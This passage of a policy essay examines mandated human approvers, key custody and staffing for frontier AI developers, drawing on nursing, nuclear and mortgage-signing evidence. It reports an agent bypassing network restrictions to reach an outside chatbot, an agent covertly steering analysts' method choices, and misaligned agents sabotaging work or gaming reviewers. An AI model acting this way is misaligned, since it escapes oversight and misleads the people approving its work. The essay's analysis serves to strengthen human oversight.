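The officers also have an easier job than an AI approver, because they only check that the participants follow the script and that the key signs the right data. They do not have to decide whether signing is a good idea. A hardware module can prove that three people used their cards, but not that any of them thought about the request.

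### Written rules and enforced rules

A company could put every decision in the list above into a written policy without changing anything about its computers. An agent or engineer could still start a run or copy the weights without approval, and the policy would matter only if someone found out. Agents have already got around restrictions that companies meant to contain them.

A stronger version puts the rule in the software. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives an example in which promoting a detection model requires approval from someone with the role "ModelRiskValidator". The software handles this human authorization separately from ordinary permissions. It also checks the model's fingerprint and attaches its documentation. But the code specifies a role, so the rule works only if the company never gives that role to an AI agent's account. Anyone who can edit the code can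 also remove the requirement.

When the keys are kept in hardware, editing the code is not enough to bypass human approval, because the weights stay encrypted or the required signature is missing until people use their physical devices. But the chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so someone who takes over a running server may be able to copy them. A signature check on training jobs also does little if an administrator can start a job without going through the scheduler.

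A regulator should ask who can bypass each control, and count those people and agents as approvers. If a policy requires approval from three of seven key holders, but two infrastructure engineers can each override the system, the rule in practice is "three of seven, or either of two". The engineers may be trustworthy, but a law that regulates only the key holders would not cover them.

Controls that withstand such bypasses will take time to build. Clymer and colleagues expected that defending model software against the most capable attackers would take years of work and require measures well beyond those leading developers had at the time. A mandate could start by requiring signed approvals for training runs and releases, which need mostly ordinary software, and give companies longer to put the weights under hardware keys.

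### Why security experts want fewer people near the weights

Minimum staffing rules appear to conflict with security advice to limit access, since an attacker could bribe, threaten or deceive each additional person who has it. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. Stix and colleagues likewise propose that companies limit access to their most advanced internal systems according to need, and possibly security clearance.

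The best reply is that people can approve access to the weights without having it themselves. The seven people in a 3-of-7 scheme can have cards that unlock the weights for someone else's approved job but don't let the cardholders read them. They would see who wants access, for what purpose, on which machines and for how long. A company could therefore raise the number of approvers from one to seven while cutting the number of people who can read the weights from fifty to five, which would satisfy both the mandate and the security advice.

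This resolves most of the conflict, but two risks remain. Approvers of a training run or a release need more information than approvers of a file transfer, and some of it, such as details of the training method, could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. Operators with stop authority need working controls, which an attacker could use to cause disruption. These risks seem acceptable, since leaked test results and an unnecessary pause do less damage than stolen weights, but they are a reason to keep the group of approvers small and to show each approver only what the decision requires.

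AI agents complicate the calculation more than the extra approvers do. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI research systems inside the companies have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models, and an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that an AI model with authorized access at a government agency can leak information or commit sabotage as a human insider can, but that most existing insider-risk rules refer only to "a person" or "personnel".

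A staffing mandate should count AI agents as well as people toward its limits on access to model weights, but only people toward the required number of approvers. If the access limits counted only people, a company could remove forty-five engineers from the access list, give their work to agents with the same permissions and report that its weights were safer than before.

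## How many people, and how much delay

If only people count toward the required approvers, lawmakers still have to decide how many to require. Other industries have used three methods. The simplest is to name posts that someone must always hold, as in a nuclear control room. Hospitals often use a ratio of staff to patients. Under the third method, which NuScale used, the company analyzes its own tasks and a regulator approves the resulting staffing plan.

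### Posts that somebody always holds

A fixed post is easy to write into law and easy to check, since an inspector can phone at night and see who answers. But it takes more people than it appears to. A week has 168 hours, so a single round-the-clock post needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or training. If each person is away for six weeks a year and spends a tenth of the remaining time in training, the post needs 5.3 people. A post that requires two people at once needs about eleven.

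This expense makes sense for stop authority, because agents and training runs continue overnight. It is much harder to justify for reserved decisions, such as starting a large run or releasing a model, because those can wait until Monday.

More people would not always make a halt faster. Pistillo and colleagues describe a September 2026 incident at OpenAI in which an agent bypassed network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Unless someone paused the agent well before ending the run, the response took far longer than OpenAI's 30-minute limit. A second reviewer would probably have helped less than clear authority to stop the run.

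The main weakness of a fixed post is that the number of staff stays the same as the work grows. The nuclear staffing table adjusts for how many reactors are running, but a utility needs years to build another reactor, while an AI company can start ten thousand more agents in an afternoon.

### Why a ratio to agents fails

A rule could set a minimum ratio of people to agents, but the number of people required would grow with the number of agents. Anthropic has about 30,000 research and engineering agents, so a rule of one person per 100 agents would require 300 people. If the number of agents grew tenfold, it would require 3,000, more than half of the company's workforce of 5,300. Some at the company expect fewer people per agent. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created its coding tool Claude Code, describing a future stage in which "hundreds to thousands of agents run" and people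 look only at exceptions.

The number of agents is also a poor measure of the work, since a company can split one job among any number of them. The number of transcripts that monitors flag is somewhat better. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. If each took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take about 420 full-time reviewers. Anthropic could afford that, though most of the flags are presumably false alarms and the work would be tedious.

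A company decides how sensitive its monitors are, so if the law required one reviewer per fixed number of flags, the cheapest way to comply would be to make the monitors flag less. The company would then have fewer reviewers and worse monitoring.

Pistillo and colleagues also consider what happens when an incident sets off 5,000 flags at once. At 50 reviews a week, people would need 100 weeks to clear them, and new flags would pile up in the meantime. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because people now review 50 a week after automated filtering and may be able to review more. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. At ten minutes each, 5,000 transcripts would take about 830 hours to read, which 100 trained people could finish in a long day. A mandate could therefore require a company to have a reserve of trained staff it can call in, without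 having to employ them all as full-time reviewers. Without such a reserve, a company with a large backlog may let AI agents resolve the flags.

Random sampling avoids some of this problem, and Bodkin and colleagues propose using it to limit the burden of their comprehension audits. Suppose 5% of a company's research contributions have a serious flaw that an auditor would recognize. If auditors examine 59 at random, they have a 0.95⁵⁹ chance, or just under 5%, of missing every flawed one. The chance is the same whether the company produced ten thousand contributions or a million, so the number of auditors need not grow with the number of agents. However, if a misaligned agent sabotaged only one contribution in 10,000, the same sample would have about a 0.6% chance of including it. Sampling can therefore show that a company's staff have generally lost track of their work, but it is very unlikely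 to catch rare sabotage.

Without a rule, human review tends to become sparser as output grows. Bodkin and colleagues analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found that the volume of code had grown while the number of human review comments per line had fallen. The comment rate was far lower for accounts that ran fleets of automated agents.

### Staffing plans based on the work

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research requires and the oversight it actually gets. A company with enough capable staff may still have a gap if it decides that their time is too valuable to spend on checking. Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents produce more work to check and may make more mistakes, but they also leave detailed logs and can free researchers to do the checking.

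The paper mentions that policymakers may need to decide on a legal minimum of human involvement, but it doesn't propose a number. Several of its metrics could help a regulator choose one, including a list of the actions AI systems may take with and without human approval, a record of how researchers spend their time, and a later count of defects grouped by how closely anyone had reviewed the work.

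If 150 contributions a week need human review, each review takes four hours, and a reviewer can do 25 hours of careful reading a week, the company needs 150 × 4 ÷ 25 = 24 reviewers. The time per review is the hardest of these figures to estimate. A company could estimate it by running seeded tests that give reviewers different amounts of time, to find the point at which extra time stops helping them catch more.

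*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* uses data on 183,085 adult patients at eight public hospitals in Catalonia and calculates how much nursing they needed from the severity of their conditions. Patients needed an average of 4.5 hours a day, but nurses had only 2.6 hours available for each. Patients who got more than 90% of the required care had less than half the risk of dying. That difference is too large to attribute to nursing alone, partly because sicker patients need more hours and so are more likely to fall short of 90%. Hospitals can still use the calculation to find how many nursing hours they lack, which a fixed ratio would not show.

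A sensible mandate for AI developers would probably require fixed posts for stopping operations and base the staffing for reviewing them on the tasks involved, starting from a crude minimum as the NRC did. It would not tie staff numbers to the number of agents.

### What nurse ratios did in California and Queensland

The best evidence on whether minimum staffing numbers work comes from nursing. California passed a law on nurse staffing ratios in 1999. The ratios took effect in January 2004, after years of hearings in which unions and hospitals proposed different figures. They ranged from two patients per nurse in intensive care to six in psychiatric units, according to the Leonard Davis Institute of Health Economics (2010).

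*The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) compared hospitals that had been short of the standard with hospitals that already met it, before the law (2000–2002) and after (2005–2006). The standard for general wards was five patients per nurse. At the 53 hospitals with the heaviest loads, nurses averaged more than seven patients each in 2002, and their loads then fell sharply. The study found no evidence that the law reduced bedsores or deaths from complications that prompt treatment can often cure. Deaths from these complications declined after 2004, but they also declined at hospitals that had already met the standard.

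In *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?*, Raja (2023) made a similar comparison with patient data up to 2008 and found more benefit. Patients in the affected hospitals got 58 more minutes of nursing a day, and the wage bill per patient day rose by 9%. Heart attack patients went home 5% sooner and were no more likely to be readmitted within 30 days, which suggests that hospitals were not discharging them too early. Intensive care units, which had been under a ratio since the 1970s, changed little, as one would expect if the new law caused the changes elsewhere.

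Raja found no effect on deaths in hospital, possibly because patients in critical condition are usually in intensive care, where the rules had not changed. The reduction in length of stay was 2.6% in the first year, too small to distinguish from chance, and 6.9% after three years. An early evaluation of a staffing mandate for AI developers could easily miss a real benefit.

Besides hiring more nurses, the hospitals relied more on younger and less qualified ones and cut their capacity by 14%, or 16 beds on average. An AI developer could similarly comply by hiring inexperienced reviewers, which is a good reason to specify qualifications as well as numbers. It could also run fewer agents. Fewer hospital beds may force patients to go elsewhere, but some supporters of an AI mandate would consider fewer unsupervised agents a success.

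*Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) gives more optimistic figures, based on a survey of 22,336 nurses. In California, 88% of nurses on general wards had no more than five patients, compared with 33% in Pennsylvania and 19% in New Jersey, as reported in California Healthline's *Study: California's Nurse-Patient Ratios Boost Patient Outcomes*. The paper estimates from a statistical model that matching California's staffing would have reduced deaths among general surgery patients by 10.6% in Pennsylvania and 13.9% in New Jersey. But neither state made the change, and California differs from both in many other ways.

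Queensland, Australia, introduced nurse-to-patient ratios in selected hospitals in 2016. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 that had no ratios, using records of almost half a million patients from before the change and two years after it. The odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the others, though the rise could have been chance. The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

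This is the strongest result in favor of ratios, but it has limits. The government did not choose the hospitals at random, so something else about them may have changed. Only 36 of the 55 had reliable staffing measurements. The state health department, which had an interest in the policy looking good, helped pay for the study.

Together, the studies show fairly convincingly that a legal minimum can raise staffing. Patients probably benefit, though how much is uncertain. This evidence only partly supports a mandate for AI developers, because an extra nurse helps patients directly, while an extra human reviewer helps only if she finds problems that the monitors and other reviewers have missed. No study has measured how often that happens.

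Compliance also depends on where the rule applies. Nurses' unions worried that California could only demand an "action plan" from a hospital that broke the rules, not fine it, but staffing still rose. South Korea's law requires two nurses for every five patients, but only 63% of larger hospitals met it in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

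### Reported and actual staffing in nursing homes

US nursing homes have shown how far reported staffing can differ from actual staffing. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* explains that officials still struggle to define, measure and enforce the "sufficient" staffing that a 1987 law requires. For years, the federal website that compares homes relied on numbers the homes reported themselves, covering the two weeks before an inspection. In 2018 it switched to payroll records. Jordan Rau of Kaiser Health News reported that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, and that the average fell by 12%.

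The payroll records also show staffing day by day. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) tracked about 15,650 homes and found an average of 3.85 staff hours per resident per day. Total staffing was about 17% lower at weekends, and registered nurse staffing was 38% lower. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (*Health Affairs*, 2019) found that staffing rose around the annual inspection and dropped again afterwards.

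A yearly average reported to a regulator could hide the same gaps at an AI company. Agents run through the weekend, and the OpenAI incident with the outside chatbot took place on a Sunday (September 20, 2026, according to the Press Trust of India). Regulators should ask for daily records that the company already needs for other purposes, such as payroll, door badges and approval logs. Fluctuations in staffing matter even where the average is adequate. In *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, an English study of 138,133 hospital patients, each day with fewer registered nurses than usual for the ward was associated with a 3% higher risk of death.

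In 2024 the federal government tried to replace "sufficient" with a number. Its rule required 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day and a registered nurse on site around the clock. The rule gave nursing homes several years to comply, but a federal court in Texas struck down the main requirements in April 2025, partly because Congress had already required a registered nurse for eight hours a day and the agency had no authority to require twenty-four. A few months later Congress blocked enforcement until 2034, and the agency repealed the staffing minimums in December 2025.

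Federal rules now require nursing homes to have a registered nurse for only eight hours a day, with other licensed nurses and aides available at all times, according to *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types*. In 2022, the best-staffed tenth of homes provided more than 4.88 hours of nursing care per resident per day, and the worst-staffed tenth provided less than 2.79. State minimums range from none to Florida's 3.6 hours.

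Lawmakers who want a staffing mandate for AI should either write the number into the statute or explicitly authorize a regulator to set it. If the statute required only "adequate human oversight" and an agency later added a number, the requirement would be open to the same challenge.

### What the delay costs

For the largest developers, salaries are probably the smaller expense. The more serious cost is time, and it grows as everything else gets faster. Amdahl's law, in its full form, gives the overall speedup when people's work takes up a share *h* of the original time and machines do the rest *k* times faster:

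speedup = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *k*)

A hypothetical 90-day development cycle has 84 days of work that AI could do and three decisions reserved for humans, each taking two days: starting the training run, deploying the model internally and releasing it. The decisions take up 7% of the cycle. If the other work becomes ten times faster, it takes 8.4 days, so the whole cycle takes 14.4 days and the decisions take up 42% of it.

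| Speed of the automatable work | Length of the cycle | Share taken by human decisions | Length without the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 90 days | 7% | 84 days |
| 10 times faster | 14.4 days | 42% | 8.4 days |
| 50 times faster | 7.7 days | 78% | 1.7 days |
| Instant | 6 days | 100% | 0 days |

At ten times the speed, a company with the three decisions completes 25 cycles a year, while a rival without them completes 43. At fifty times the speed, the first completes 48 and the rival 217. The decisions take as long as before, but they grow from a small part of the schedule to most of it.

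The example exaggerates the share of the cycle spent on decisions, because much of a real cycle goes to running chips at full capacity, which better agents may not speed up much. If 40 of the 84 days were computation that nobody could shorten, making the other 44 days of work ten times faster would give a cycle of 50.4 days, with decisions taking only 12% of it. A company can also reduce the wait without skipping any review. Approvers can read test results as they come in, and the chips can run other experiments until the approvers decide.

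Shortening the cycle from 90 days to 14.4 also raises the number of decisions approvers face each year from about 12 to 76, and the time they spend on them from 24 days to 152. A panel of senior executives could manage the slower schedule alongside their other work but could hardly manage the faster one. The company would have to appoint more approvers or let them rush, so a staffing minimum that looked generous when the law passed could become inadequate within a year or two.

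The usual objection to delay is competition. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". If so, losing a few days in every cycle could decide which company or country comes out ahead. A binding law would remove much of the worry about domestic rivals, but it would not slow developers abroad.

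Supporters can reply that the rule is meant to delay a few decisions. A company that trains a new model every two weeks needs time for people to look at the last one before work on the next begins. Some researchers want longer delays than a staffing mandate would cause. According to Bodkin and colleagues, one recent proposal includes a mandatory lag before a company may use a new model for any AI research. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open statement *Pacing the Frontier*, so the idea has support among people whose work would be delayed.

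This reply is persuasive for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, but it does not justify making a researcher wait two days for permission to repeat an experiment. A two-day delay is much more useful if approvers spend it questioning the test results than if the request sits in someone's inbox, though both slow the company equally. At present automation speeds, requiring three real decisions per cycle seems to slow a company only a little. At fifty times the speed, the same requirement would hold companies back so much that no government could easily impose it unless other countries had similar rules.

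Smaller developers have a separate complaint, which is that fixed posts require the same number of people whatever the size of the company. Three round-the-clock posts need about 16 people, which is 0.3% of Anthropic's staff but more than a quarter of a 60-person start-up. A computing threshold would exempt most start-ups, since few train models at the frontier. For those that do, the rule could require the posts only while a large run or a large group of agents is active. Several small companies could also share an outside team of night operators, provided the operators could halt the systems without being able to read the weights or the research.

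## Whether required approvers judge for themselves

A company could employ every approver its staffing plan calls for and still leave the decisions to its AI agents. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled a similar problem in ordinary firms. A boss has the right to choose a project, and both she and a subordinate look into the options. The boss has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. If the boss knows, she picks her favorite. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his favorite and she approves it, because on average it beats doing nothing. If neither knows, they do nothing, since a project chosen blindly could be a disaster.

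The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose an approver at an AI company can work out the best option in 30% of cases, and the agent that writes the proposals can in 90%. The agent then decides 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the cases, about twice as many as the approver. If the proposals get harder to understand while the agent stays as capable, the approver's share shrinks further.

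| Cases the approver understands (*E*) | Approver decides | Agent decides (*e* = 0.9) | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 30% | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 2% | 2% | 88% | 10% |

The approver could resist by working harder, but the model also explains why she may not. Let α be the chance that the subordinate's favorite project is the one the boss would have chosen. The boss gains a fraction 1 − α*e* of a good project's value by studying the options herself. With *e* at 0.9, that is 55% if α is 0.5 but only about 15% if α is 0.95. An approver whose agents have been right for months has little to gain from checking, so she may stop even if she isn't lazy. But a misaligned agent that behaved well until it had a reason not to would earn the same trust.

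Pistillo and colleagues cite the model for the general rule that people tend to ratify what their agents propose. But the model is theoretical and depends on the boss approving proposals she doesn't understand. An AI company could tell its approvers to refuse such proposals. With *E* at 30%, this would block the 63% of cases that the agent now decides. Many of those proposals would be sound, so few companies would keep the policy for long.

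Aghion and Tirole also gave bosses a good reason to delegate decisions, which is that subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. This reason mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, which can keep producing proposals however often people reject them.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. In the underlying paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption on 50 professional analysts. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work out whether an advisory program had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative and whether the cooperative should expand the program.

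*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices about method that the analysts had to make before the final recommendation, each between two defensible options. They could measure success by yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating cost, compare the farms with either of two standard statistical methods, cover all member farms or only those enrolled in the program, and weight the results by production or count every farm equally. A separate coin flip for each analyst and each choice determined which option the agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and nobody told the analysts about the coin flips.

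The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent recommended, so the analysts would have agreed with it about half the time even if they had all preferred the same method and ignored the agent. The agent's influence was smaller than 86% suggests, but still very large. If a share *s* of choices simply followed the agent and the rest ignored it, agreement would be *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, which equals 86% when *s* is 72%.

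Pistillo and colleagues report the 86% correctly, but they leave out that it covers only the four choices of method, in which neither option was wrong. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was much weaker. Among analysts whose agent favored expanding the program, 54% recommended expansion, compared with 36% of the others. If the agent had no influence, an effect this large would have had about a 7% chance of appearing in the main analysis, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*. By that stage the analysts had their own estimates to compare with a threshold, but those estimates depended on the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the program from the agent's leanings on method alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

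Decisions reserved for humans usually come at the end of a long chain of smaller ones. An executive could decide for herself whether to release a model, but rely on a safety estimate that AI agents had shaped through a dozen reasonable choices about which tests to run and how to score them.

Most of the analysts did not report the agent's influence. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half thought the recommendation was more their own than the agent's, and Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the agent had influenced that half about as much as the rest. A regulator would therefore learn very little by asking approvers whether they had exercised independent judgment.

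TecnoAndroid objects that people can follow a sound argument without giving up their judgment. That's true, and some of the analysts were surely persuaded. But they would have heard an equally persuasive argument for the other option if the coin had landed differently, so their judgment had little influence on the outcome. The more serious limits are that the experiment used a single task and that the researchers deliberately made the agents' preferences strong. The experiment also can't show how many analysts would have accepted a bad proposal, because none of the proposals were bad.

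By contrast, an Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. However, a model classified those sessions by reading the transcripts, and it might well have classified the 50 analysts as making their own decisions too.

### When the machine is wrong

Research on automation bias usually uses tasks with a right answer, so that accepting the machine's advice can be a mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of these suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better,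 but their accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

Experience doesn't always help, either. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer aid. Six people are far too few to prove that experts are more vulnerable, but the result is a reason not to treat seniority as a safeguard.

TecnoAndroid reports that Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people in which the AI's hints were always wrong. Participants could say they didn't know, but did so much less often when they had a hint. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalizing wrong ones barely helped, so a bonus for careful approvers may not be enough.

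The broadest evidence is more mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person tended to make the result worse. This weakens the case for a mandate meant to catch ordinary errors. It is much less relevant to sabotage, because a misaligned agent could perform very well on ordinary decisions and then use an important one to cause harm.

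### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic has published two figures for how often users approve these requests, 97% in one post and 93% in another, as the newsletter writer mvidmar noticed.

Neither figure shows that reviewers are rubber-stamping, because most of these commands are presumably harmless. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposals are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 20 and approve 98%. A reviewer who refused 20 at random would have the same approval rate but would probably miss all the dangerous ones. Likewise, a safety board that has never refused a release may be weak, or its staff may only bring it models that are ready.

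Measuring deference requires a baseline rate of agreement, as it did in the analysts' experiment. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* gives an example in which evaluators agreed with the AI's recommendation about 75% of the time when they saw it and 54% when they judged without it. The 21-point difference measures deference better than the 75% does. Okoone is a technology vendor summarizing someone else's research, so the numbers deserve some caution, but a company could easily make this comparison with its own approvers.

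Measuring what reviewers miss requires knowing which proposals are bad. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, according to mvidmar. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode, which uses an automated classifier to check commands, caught 89%. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default, as Renascence notes. Catch rates also don't measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

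Even if the numbers are taken at face value, human review adds some protection. If people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands the classifier missed, using both would cut the share that got through from 11% to 9.5%. The benefit would be larger if people noticed different things from the classifier, and smaller if the same commands fooled both. An AI company's own safety reviewers might also do better than paid testers, since they have more training and more time for each case.

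### Ten thousand signatures a month

The experience of US mortgage lenders shows that a legally required signature can mean little. In many states, a lender has to go to court to take a house from a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender usually supports its case with an affidavit, a statement sworn before a notary by someone with personal knowledge of the loan records. The signatory can face prosecution for lying.

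Foreclosures surged after the housing crash, and lenders set up teams to sign the paperwork. Jeffrey Stephan, who led one of these teams at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month. That is about one a minute over 21 eight-hour days. He admitted that he had not checked the loan records himself, though he claimed personal knowledge of the facts in the affidavits. When the practice, soon known as robo-signing, became public in 2010, several large lenders suspended foreclosures. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states.

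Most of the affidavits may still have been substantially correct. Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and found that the borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments. They also found some foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial repayment plan. In these cases, a person who read the file could have changed the outcome.

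The affidavit rule already had several features that people would want in an AI staffing mandate. It required an identifiable human with knowledge of the case, an oath and a witness. But it didn't limit how many affidavits one person could sign, and lenders had a strong incentive to keep the number high. Homeowners' lawyers exposed the practice by questioning signatories under oath. An AI company's approvers rarely face questions from anyone who would benefit from showing that they didn't read the file. This is a good argument for the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

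### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requirements like these can do more harm than good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies on algorithms governments use for decisions such as whom to release before trial. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. They follow bad advice from the algorithm, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse.

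Green's more damaging argument is that a human in the process makes a flawed system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject. Vendors and officials can then blame the human when something goes wrong. Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its form of human oversight works. The public could review this evidence before the agency adopted the tool.

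Johann Laux accepts much of the diagnosis in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) but draws a more hopeful conclusion. Democracies don't expect officials to be wise or honest all the time, so they limit terms of office, require reasons and let courts review decisions. Laux thinks similar arrangements could make human overseers more reliable. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers put people into automated systems for many purposes besides correcting errors, such as slowing the process down or treating the people affected with dignity, and that a rule should specify which of these purposes it serves.

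This second reply supports the case for a staffing mandate at AI developers more than the first does. Green's critique is strongest against approvers who are there mainly to catch errors, and much weaker against those who are there to refuse an executive's improper order.

Green's argument also applies imperfectly to AI developers because their alternative is different. A government agency can decide not to buy an algorithm and let its staff decide as before. AI developers are already automating their research, and without a mandate the likely result is fewer human approvals. Even a weak approver could be an improvement on that. But a mandate could still give false reassurance. A company could defend a reckless release by pointing to three signatures, and a legislature that had passed a staffing mandate might think it had dealt with the problem. Green's remedy fits quite well here. Like the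 NRC with smaller crews, a regulator could refuse to count an approval as a safeguard until the company had shown that its approvers catch problems.

### Ways to keep approvers thinking

A minimum time per decision would prevent the worst abuses. If each affidavit had required ten minutes, Stephan could have signed only about 1,000 a month. But an approver could still leave the file open and answer email instead of reading it.

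Some experimental evidence supports slowing people down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs on 199 people who made decisions with AI advice. One design made them wait for the advice, another made them decide before seeing it, and a third showed it only if they asked. People accepted wrong answers less often with these designs than when they were just given the advice and an explanation. They tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which suggests that staff would press a company to drop them. The study used an everyday task with no professional stakes, so the effect on a safety board could be larger or smaller.

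It is probably worth having approvers write down their view before they read the agent's recommendation, but this may not be enough. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that some of Anthropic's analysts had already taken a side when the agent gave its opinion, and that they switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. A signed page of reasons is a much stronger commitment than a preference mentioned in passing, so a written case might hold up better. It would also leave a record. If an approver wrote that she would delay a release unless a certain test result improved, and then approved it though the result hadn't changed, someone could ask her why.

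Showing approvers the opposing case may also help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied evaluators who knew that an AI model was usually but not always right. Seeing arguments for both answers made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched the questions online became more confident in the model's answers, even the incorrect ones. Turner suggests instructing an agent to state its choices openly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This takes little effort and seems sensible for ordinary work. For a reserved decision, it would be safer to have a separate system argue the opposing case, because a misaligned agent could deliberately argue it badly.

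The Halden experiment with nuclear crews is one reason to give approvers information that the proposing agent has not selected. For example, approvers could have direct access to the raw test results and to a colleague who has rerun a few of the tests. It would help if the colleague chose the method without seeing the agent's choice, since the analysts' experiment shows that correct calculations can still depend on someone else's preferences.

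The case for regular practice without AI rests mostly on evidence that skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how often doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centers found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they worked without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% before the centers introduced an AI detection tool to 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. It also did not test whether practice would have prevented the decline. An AI company could still have reviewers work through some old cases unaided, if only to find out how much they can do.

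### Planting mistakes on purpose

A seeded test measures an approver's judgment directly, because whoever planted the flaw knows what the approver should have found. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags at airport checkpoints. The machine then identifies the picture as a test, whether or not the screener flagged it, and records any miss.

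The pictures may also improve the screeners' attention, because people often overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Approvers who see a seriously flawed proposal once a year are in the second situation, and seeding makes flaws less rare for them.

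Planted pictures test only the person watching the screen, so good results on them don't prove that the whole checkpoint works. Human testers can also exploit a careless pat-down. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. A seeding program also needs someone to keep proper records. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the TSA to make sure its testing data were complete.

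US clinical laboratories face a stricter version. For many kinds of test, an approved outside program sends a laboratory samples, typically five at a time, three times a year, without disclosing the correct results. Staff must treat them like patients' samples and may not compare answers with another laboratory. A laboratory that repeatedly fails can lose permission to perform the test, and one that deliberately sends its samples elsewhere for analysis can lose its certificate. The weakness is that staff generally know which samples come from the program and may take extra care with them.

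Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies plant flawed proposals among the reserved decisions their approvers consider and report what share the approvers override. They also want companies to plant flaws in agents' ordinary work, such as a code change that gives an outsider hidden access, and measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have already let Apollo Research test some of their monitors this way. Extending the tests to people should not be very difficult technically, but someone outside the approval process would have to ensure that planted proposals could not take effect if approved.

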